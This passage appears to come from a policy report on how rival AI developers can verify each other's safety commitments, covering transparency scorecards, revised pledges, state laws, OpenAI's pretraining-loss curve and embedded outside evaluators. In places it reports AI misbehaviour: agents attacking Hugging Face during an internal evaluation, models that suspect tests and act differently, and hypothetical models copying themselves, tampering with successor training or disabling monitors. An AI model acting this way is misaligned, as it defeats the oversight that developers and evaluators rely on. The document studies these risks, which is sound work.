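Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 percent. If both had scored at random, awarding about half the points, they would have agreed on roughly 50 percent. The whole team then discussed the 117 disagreements, an average of seven per company. Anthropic finished only one point out of 30 behind OpenAI, so their order means very little.

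Some points were also easy to earn. Companies that make no audio or image models got full marks for promising to watermark what such models produce. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. Wang and colleagues themselves doubt that such broad commitments are meaningful.

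*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded 13 companies on how much they disclose, whether or not they had promised to disclose it. IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The average was 40, well below the previous year's, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). Companies revealed least about their training data and compute, which a rival would need to know to check a limit on training. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, submitted their own reports, and the researchers prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025). A low score may therefore partly reflect a company's decision not to take part.

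The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on expert judgment. The institute, an advocacy group, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, organized it under 37 indicators, and gave it to seven reviewers. Each reviewer graded the companies in six areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute published the averages but kept the individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed.

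| Company | White House indicators it showed it had met (2024) | Safety index grade (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ |
| Google (index: Google DeepMind) | 77% | C |
| Meta | 67% | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | F |

Meta did fairly well in the left-hand column and poorly in the right-hand one. The two assessments have different dates and also measure different things. Wang and colleagues checked whether a company had published evidence of following a particular promise, while the reviewers judged whether its practices were good enough. A rival that wants to know whether Meta keeps its word should give more weight to the left-hand column, though it too mostly measures paperwork.

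The Midas Project, a watchdog group, publishes case histories of companies that changed or appeared to break their safety policies. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several cases and includes the companies' replies. Such accounts are more useful than a grade to a competitor deciding whether to react.

### What a missing point can mean

A zero from Wang and colleagues can mean that a company broke its promise, kept it without publishing proof, or made a promise too vague to judge. A rival might resume racing after a clear breach, but it would do better to ask for evidence if only the proof is missing, and to renegotiate the wording if the promise is vague.

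xAI provides the clearest case of a broken promise. In August 2025 it published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. xAI's defense was that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for writing code. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control is arguably greater when a model works as an agent, as coding models often do. A limit is worth little to competitors if the company can announce an exception after a model fails the test.

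Google may have kept a promise without publishing the evidence. Its framework calls for new safety evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a version of Gemini 3 that reasons at length. The new version scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked for new evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had run additional evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. Google did not publish them at the time. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which suggests that the updated Deep Think had been running on a new model. If so, the spokesperson's first statement was wrong,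 and a rival has less reason to believe the claim about additional evaluations without seeing the results.

OpenAI cited vague wording in its Preparedness Framework to defend itself in a dispute about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in the same month. It had rated the model's cybersecurity capability as "High", and the framework appears to require safeguards against misalignment at that rating. OpenAI conceded in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It called the wording "ambiguous" and said that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to evaluate. On this reading, OpenAI might never have to apply the safeguards, because it could not establish that a model needed them. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both concluded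 that the text was not ambiguous, but no independent body could settle the question.

The vagueness of some White House commitments is less disputed. The companies promised bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who report flaws. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported a year later that the programs at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, thought that even a program with this exclusion arguably complied.

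How much a rival can learn from a developer's silence depends on how often developers that keep their promises publish evidence of it. Suppose a rival is 80 percent sure that a developer keeps a security promise, and that developers that break such promises never publish evidence. If 40 percent of the developers that keep them publish, silence should lower the rival's confidence to about 71 percent. If 95 percent publish, silence should lower it to about 17 percent. A duty to publish therefore makes a missing report much more informative.

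Companies can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it beforehand. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached dangerous limits. A scorecard that uses only the current wording would not show these changes, so competitors need to keep dated copies of each other's policies.

### What California and New York require

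California's SB 53 turned some voluntary practices into legal duties. It applies most fully to developers that exceed its compute threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. With each new frontier model they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks, including how far outside evaluators took part. New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers less time to report incidents.

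| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Safety framework | Publish and follow it | Publish and follow it |
| Critical safety incidents | Report to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Report to the state within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

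Much of the information that would be most useful to a rival goes only to officials. Under SB 53, developers regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, but the public cannot see these summaries or the incident reports. Developers can also remove trade secrets from what they publish. The incidents that SB 53 requires them to report mostly involve deaths, injuries or catastrophic risks, so a developer might not have to report an AI agent that broke into another company's computers but hurt nobody.

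Winshell (2025) says in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill before it passed. Gallagher objects mainly that both state laws still let companies write the rules and judge for themselves whether they have followed them. SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, so the dispute about GPT-5.3-Codex was also about compliance with the law. The Midas Project alleged a violation, and OpenAI said it had complied.

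California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI over other events. His office was already investigating the attack on Hugging Face when he subpoenaed the company in late September, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). He filed the lawsuit on 15 November, alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). These are only allegations so far. If the case reaches trial, competitors may see internal records that they could not have demanded themselves. Ziosi (2026) points out in *Trust but Verify* that how California applies its law will also matter elsewhere.

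### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

A week after the lawsuit, OpenAI published measurements of how well its successive models had learned to predict text during pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, though no law required it to (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pachocki acknowledged that this would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought that shared safety measures were more urgent.

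The measure, called pretraining loss or log-perplexity, is the logarithm of perplexity, on which Pachocki would partly base his common limits. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it:

1. Show the model some text it has not seen, and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next.
2. Take the natural logarithm of each probability and drop the minus sign.
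3. Average the results. As with perplexity, lower is better.

If a model gave three correct tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.25, the losses on those tokens would be 0.11, 0.69 and 1.39, for an average loss of 0.73. A model that always gave the correct token a 50 percent chance would have a loss of 0.69. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities to appear when loss on OpenAI's test reaches about 0.68 to 0.70.

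OpenAI's record of pretraining loss covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

A rival would want to know whether that speed will last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the speed might not last. The record fits this account fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses. OpenAI's chart omits training compute, which would help to show how much of the recent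 gain came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

Competitors can repeat METR's arithmetic and ask whether the trend fits what they know of OpenAI's products, but they cannot repeat the measurements, because the test text is OpenAI's own code and OpenAI has not given them its base models. OpenAI admits the test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be an artifact of the measurement. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. METR plotted the models by release date, so if OpenAI began releasing models sooner after training them, progress would look faster than it was.

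Tokenizers cause even more trouble when companies compare their models' losses with each other's. Suppose one company's tokenizer splits a file of 1,000 characters into 250 tokens and its model's average loss per token is 0.80, for a total loss of 200. Another company's tokenizer splits the same file into 400 tokens and its model averages 0.55, for a total of 220. The second model looks much better per token, although it predicted the whole file less well. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warns that a simple comparison would mislead in this way because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. On a shared text, such as one held by a neutral facility, the companies could correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters.

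Even a perfect measure of pretraining would miss the reinforcement learning that follows it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates that models with downloadable weights, compared at the same pretraining loss, gained capability about 52 percent as fast as the best such models overall (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent). If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap on pretraining loss could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. A developer could publish an honest record showing flat pretraining loss while its models kept improving quickly.

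Anthropic answered within two weeks with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's own loss curve and described the limits of loss as a measure. According to Lorica's summary, Anthropic objected that a cap would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that companies could spend the wait finding better ways to train. The exchange resembles the gradual openness that Askell and colleagues recommended, since each company revealed something of value without a contract. Neither company had yet agreed to a limit, so the curves do not show whether anyone kept a promise. They would be more useful as a baseline for judging a company's later claim that it had slowed down, particularly if an embedded evaluator confirmed them.

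### When a false statement becomes expensive

OpenAI gave up some commercial secrecy by publishing its figures, but that alone does not make them credible, because a false curve might have revealed less. A competitor has more reason to believe a statement if the company making it would suffer for lying.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against American companies that mislead consumers about something likely to affect their choices. News that it was investigating AI companies came a day after the White House Accord was signed, according to Ruberry's *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (2026). Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-October. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing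 materials and privacy policies, according to an Axios source cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on 26 October, the day the company was pitching its shares to investors, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

The FTC can compare what a company told customers with what it knew if it has both the company's marketing materials and its incident records. Competitors cannot make that comparison, and they may never learn the result unless the agency brings a case. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It must first obtain an order against the company, and can then seek fines if the company violates it.

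Securities law can make a lie much more expensive. If a listed company knowingly or recklessly makes a false statement that matters to investors, and its shares fall when the truth comes out, shareholders can sue for their losses. For a company worth $1 trillion, a 1 percent fall erases $10 billion of market value. Anthropic now faces this risk. The fraud rules also cover private sales of shares. But courts often dismiss lawsuits over general claims such as "we take safety seriously", because no reasonable investor would rely on them. Courts also protect forecasts more than statements of fact. Investors could sue more easily over a false claim that a company had paused training from 4 to 18 August than over a broken promise to develop AI responsibly.

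The Lanham Act, a federal law on trademarks and advertising, also allows companies to sue a rival whose false advertising harms their business. If a developer won customers by advertising safety tests it had never run, another developer could sue and demand the test records. But a policy essay or a letter to the government might not count as advertising.

SB 53 addresses safety claims more directly, prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its framework. But its maximum penalty of $1 million is small for such companies. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's annual revenue was approaching $20 billion in early 2026, which is about $1 million every 26 minutes. The law also excuses false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This exception might have protected OpenAI if it had denied the Hugging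 Face attack before learning of its own role.

### Whether liability leads companies to promise less

A company's precise statements expose it to the most liability, and they are also the ones a rival can check. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to say less.

Anthropic's response to SB 53 is the best evidence for this concern. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. According to Gallagher, the framework defines levels of risk but does not commit Anthropic to particular safeguards at each level. The more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the compliance framework, but the framework is so easy to follow that a competitor would learn little from this finding.

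In February 2026 Anthropic also removed the central promise of its voluntary policy, which was to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Competition explains this change better than liability does. Kaplan told TIME that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, described enormous pressure to declare that models lacked the capabilities that would trigger a pause, though he did not think the pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Other developers had begun adding exceptions before California's governor signed SB 53. Five months before the signing, in April 2025, OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model.

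Legislators could limit the effect of liability by setting a minimum that every framework must contain. Gallagher compares this with accounting, where an independent board writes the standards under a federal regulator's supervision. The policy analyst Dean Ball objects that AI changes too quickly for officials to write good technical standards. His objection is stronger against rules about which safeguards are adequate than against a duty to report simple facts, such as the dates a company stopped and restarted a training run. A company could not escape this reporting duty by promising less.

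## Case reports: outside evaluators working inside AI companies

A rival has much more reason to believe a developer's statement about when it stopped and restarted a training run if an outsider has checked the dates against the training logs. Until the autumn of 2026, outside evaluators could rarely do that. They mostly tested a model shortly before its release, on terms the developer set. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. But OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication, so OpenAI could have kept an unfavorable result private.

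The UK government's AI Security Institute examined the safeguards on an earlier model, GPT-5.5, and OpenAI then said it had fixed a weakness. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the institute could not properly test the final version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the fix worked.

The embedded evaluators that Amodei and Altman promised in September were supposed to see far more. Both companies have since settled what their first evaluators may see and publish, which largely determines what a rival could learn from the evaluators.

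### Why testing a finished model may be too late

Apollo Research studies whether AI models deceive or work against their developers. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst dangers may appear while a company uses a model internally, long before release. For example, a misaligned model might run unauthorized copies of itself on the company's computers or tamper with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and evaluators can't learn about those by testing the model alone.

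Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to be an embedded evaluator. But the Hugging Face case supports the conclusion, since OpenAI's agents attacked during an internal evaluation, when outsiders had nothing to test.

Models can also recognize that someone is testing them. According to Forkast, Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced suspicion of a test in 16 percent of samples, compared with 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that the lower figure was ambiguous, because the new model might suspect tests less often or might only mention it less often. OpenAI researchers also struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in a test, because its reasoning about how it would be graded had become so elaborate by the end of one stage of reinforcement learning.

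Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of ordinary runs but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects 43 percent of the tests, testers will measure a rate of about 1.1 percent. If it suspects 95 percent, they will measure 0.1 percent. Testers can also overestimate the rate. OpenAI's researchers note that a model may recognize a test of its alignment but wrongly conclude that it should obey every instruction, including dangerous ones.

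A model may behave differently when it suspects a test. Evaluators inside a company can partly avoid this problem by reading records of the model's real work, where it has less reason to suspect one. The problem also matters less for promises about the company's own conduct, because evidence such as the dates in a training log doesn't change when an evaluator reads it.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

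On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive information but cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

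METR's first major report from inside the company drew on work that began two months before that announcement. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speedup came from AI itself. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR, but gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyze the data.

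Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, though it gave METR more access than METR had expected. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and the dates when most employees got access to those models. METR did not try the models itself, and had not asked to.

The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

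| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyze the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have been a surprise |

The lower figure in the third row has two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The overall judgment relied on evidence that METR could not publish, and some of METR's team disagreed with it. The judgment applies to well-specified tasks, where software can grade the result, and progress on messier work may have been slower.

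METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. The interviews alone could not have supported that guess. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the result.

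Readers cannot check much of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential details that might help other developers go faster. METR had kept the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table shows readers roughly where evidence is missing, although METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

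Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with many of the conclusions. He acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR recorded this reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". The report fell well short of what Cotra, who works at METR, had called for six weeks earlier, in September. She had argued that outside scientists should need to trust evaluators only not to lie, and should be able to form their own view on the hard scientific questions.

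### What the private risk report added

METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report with a private version. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

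The difference matters because companies tie their precautions to thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public sentence was defensible because the central estimate was below 2, but a rival that read only that sentence would have thought Anthropic was further from its threshold than Anthropic itself did.

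An embedded evaluator is well placed to find this kind of gap. METR compared two documents and reported that one gave a milder impression. A competitor could learn very little from that finding about how to train a model. But the review came out on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it referred to. A rival that had relied on the August report and slowed down would have learned of the problem more than three months late.

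In an earlier review in May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR (2026) also read the full text of a previous report on the risk of sabotage by the same model and judged Anthropic's redactions on four criteria, including their scope. An evaluator that sees the unredacted text can therefore review a company's redactions as well as its claims.

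### The four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organizations that would work inside the company. They were METR, Apollo, Transluce (a nonprofit laboratory that investigates how models behave) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of AI models).

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
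| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether monitors would notice | Two reports, after OpenAI has requested redactions |
| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date; probably also the strength of its monitoring | Not covered in the outline of its work that OpenAI released |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A report on released models only, after redactions |
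| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) states that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI. They will test four written claims. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes them; in plainer words, they are:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting human control.
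2. Strong tests do not lead models to attempt it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned about attempting it, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

Written claims like these partly answer Cotra's complaint that companies' statements are too vague to confirm or refute. A single log of a model disabling its monitor would disprove the third claim, but nobody could prove it completely, because the logs might have gaps or the assessors might overlook an attempt. The second claim depends on how hard the testers try, so Apollo's report will need to describe their effort as well as their result. If another company let an evaluator test the same four sentences, rivals could compare the results.

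Apollo will see selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints from training, training data, monitoring systems and records of suspicious behavior. The rules on talking to employees are stricter. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if someone OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

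OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot object to a finding merely for being unfavorable. This improves on METR's terms in June, when OpenAI's staff had to approve the whole post.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the pilot's terms. Transluce's staff will have access to a handful of models for six weeks, starting in early December, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides whether to grant any further access they request. OpenAI provides computing power and desks but no payment. The assessors can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete, unredacted findings.

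Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about internal-only models. Those are the models rivals know least about, since they can already test released models themselves. But Transluce will publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused. A competitor would learn something from a pattern of refusals, even if every finding about internal models went only to OpenAI's board.

### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's pledge

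Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organizations seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thought conversations with staff were important because they help outsiders find their blind spots.

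OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Assessors could also ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and thought the program might well satisfy the White House Accord, which asks only for an independent auditor or evaluator. But he concluded that it did not meet Altman's pledge, which OpenAI's announcement had not mentioned.

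The critics are right that OpenAI has not yet met its pledge. Transluce itself wrote that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee, and it needed permission to talk to most OpenAI staff, which would be unusual for an employee. OpenAI may still meet the pledge, as it and Transluce intend to follow up with a broader assessment in early 2027.

To a rival developer, what evaluators are asked to check matters as much as what they can access. METR will have checkpoints and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and such records could help confirm a pause like the one OpenAI announced in August. But METR's task is to look for misbehaving models, and none of the four organizations is responsible for checking whether OpenAI slowed down when it said it did. OpenAI could add that check to METR's task without giving METR much more access.

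### Carrying a verdict from one company to another

An evaluator inside one developer could act as an intermediary for another by examining secrets and passing on only a conclusion. Anthropic's reason for its redactions was that the missing evidence would have helped competitors go faster. If that is true, publishing it would have sped up the race that Anthropic wanted to slow. But a developer hiding a broken promise could give the same reason, so a rival needs someone to read the missing part and answer a question that both companies agreed on beforehand.

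Anthropic's promise not to use a frontier model in capabilities research for 14 days after training would suit this arrangement. An evaluator would read the access logs and tell OpenAI whether Anthropic had kept the promise, broken it, or provided too little evidence to tell. Even this short answer can reveal a secret, because if it always arrived two weeks after a training run, OpenAI would learn when Anthropic had finished its new model. The evaluator could avoid this by giving a single verdict for each quarter on a fixed day, whether or not Anthropic had trained anything.

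Limits on the speed of AI development are harder to verify. Suppose Anthropic had promised to improve its models no more than 1.5 times as fast as it did before October 2025. METR's best estimate of the speedup was about 2, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3, so it could hardly have declared a breach with confidence. If Anthropic had promised not to speed up at all, METR could have said that the company had probably broken its promise, since even the lowest of METR's alternative estimates was 1.1. Current methods can support a rough judgment about pace. Companies that want a more precise one would do better to make promises about something an evaluator can count, such as training compute or days without a training run.

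An evaluator must be able to return a verdict of "not enough evidence", because one forced to choose between yes and no will sometimes guess. A developer could then protect itself by refusing awkward requests, so the agreement should set out the consequences of refusal. For example, two inconclusive quarters in a row might entitle the rival to suspend its own commitment. The contract should also forbid anyone to redact the verdict, any request that the developer refused, or whether the missing material affected the conclusion. Anthropic's arrangement with METR already covers part of this, but it was meant to inform the public and gave competitors no right to an answer.

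Both developers would have to trust the evaluators, so neither should appoint them alone. Companies in arbitration often name one arbitrator each, and those two choose a third. Rival developers could do the same, pay the evaluators from a joint fund, and agree that neither can dismiss them without the other's consent. Secure chips could supply some of the facts, as described earlier, but a person would still have to decide whether an engineer's use of a new model counted as research.

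### One evaluator for every company

METR already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR's *Updates* lists two similar three-week exercises in 2026. In one, a METR employee looked for weaknesses in Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents. In the other, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities, and METR published an account of each. Because it has worked at both companies, METR can judge whether they mean the same thing by "monitoring", which an evaluator working at only one could not.

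The work would not need a large organization. Six evaluators at each of the five developers in the White House Accord would total 30 people. METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so qualified people are probably harder to find than money. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in comments cited by EconoTimes that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

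A single evaluator would also know every company's plans, which would make it an attractive target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but the records of five frontier developers would attract more capable attackers.

Secrets could also leak by accident. An evaluator who has just seen an effective training method at Anthropic might ask OpenAI's engineers whether they use it, and the engineers would infer from the question that it was worth trying. Using separate teams for each company would reduce this risk, and a small central panel could keep their standards consistent by discussing cases with the technical details removed. Evaluators would also need to wait before moving between teams or taking a job at a developer, and OpenAI's protocols already include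 cooling-off periods. Evaluators who share a flawed method could still miss the same breach at every company, so it would be sensible for a different organization to recheck a sample of the verdicts.

Evaluators also have to keep their test questions secret from the developer, because a developer that knows the questions can train for them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes privately run tests in which, as Google DeepMind researchers put it, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". An intermediary might therefore hold both the developers' secrets and secrets it must keep from them.

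Cotra reports that people have already tried a private program for sharing evidence between laboratories, and that it proved very difficult. Sharing only a verdict would ask less of a company than sharing detailed evidence, and lawyers should find it easier to approve. But the receiving company would learn nothing from a verdict about how to make its own models safer, and Cotra wanted more openness mainly so that developers could learn this from each other.

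### Who chooses the referee

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself if its employees who deal with Anthropic had to meet the legal standard of independence for accountants. He also thinks that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

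Anthropic's own criteria are mainly financial. An evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on that company for money or operations. METR comes close to meeting these criteria because it is funded by donations and takes no pay from the companies, though it does accept free use of their models. Accenture fits them less well because it has a business interest in Claude's reputation. In December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic under which it would train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. Goodfire's independence as an evaluator at OpenAI is also open to question. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work.

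METR's record is some evidence against Gyges. An evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic would not have written that the company's public report understated the acceleration, or that an earlier report did not support its own conclusion. But the finding about speed was not a severe test of METR's independence, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and news that its models were improving twice as fast may have attracted as many investors as it worried. Amodei had also said in September that AI was speeding up AI research. It would be a harder test if METR found that Anthropic had broken a promise that competitors were relying on.

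Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have the power of the state behind them. American bank examiners enter by legal right, and anyone who corruptly obstructs them commits a federal crime. Their agencies can order a bank to stop a dangerous practice and can remove its executives. A bank cannot end an examination, whereas Anthropic or OpenAI can decline to renew an evaluator's contract.

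Government supervisors are not necessarily independent either. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American lenders had some choice over which agency supervised them, and those agencies depended on fees from the lenders. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal form and came under the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. Congress abolished that office in 2010. If AI developers could choose their evaluators in the same way, they might replace strict evaluators with lenient ones, even if no one lied.

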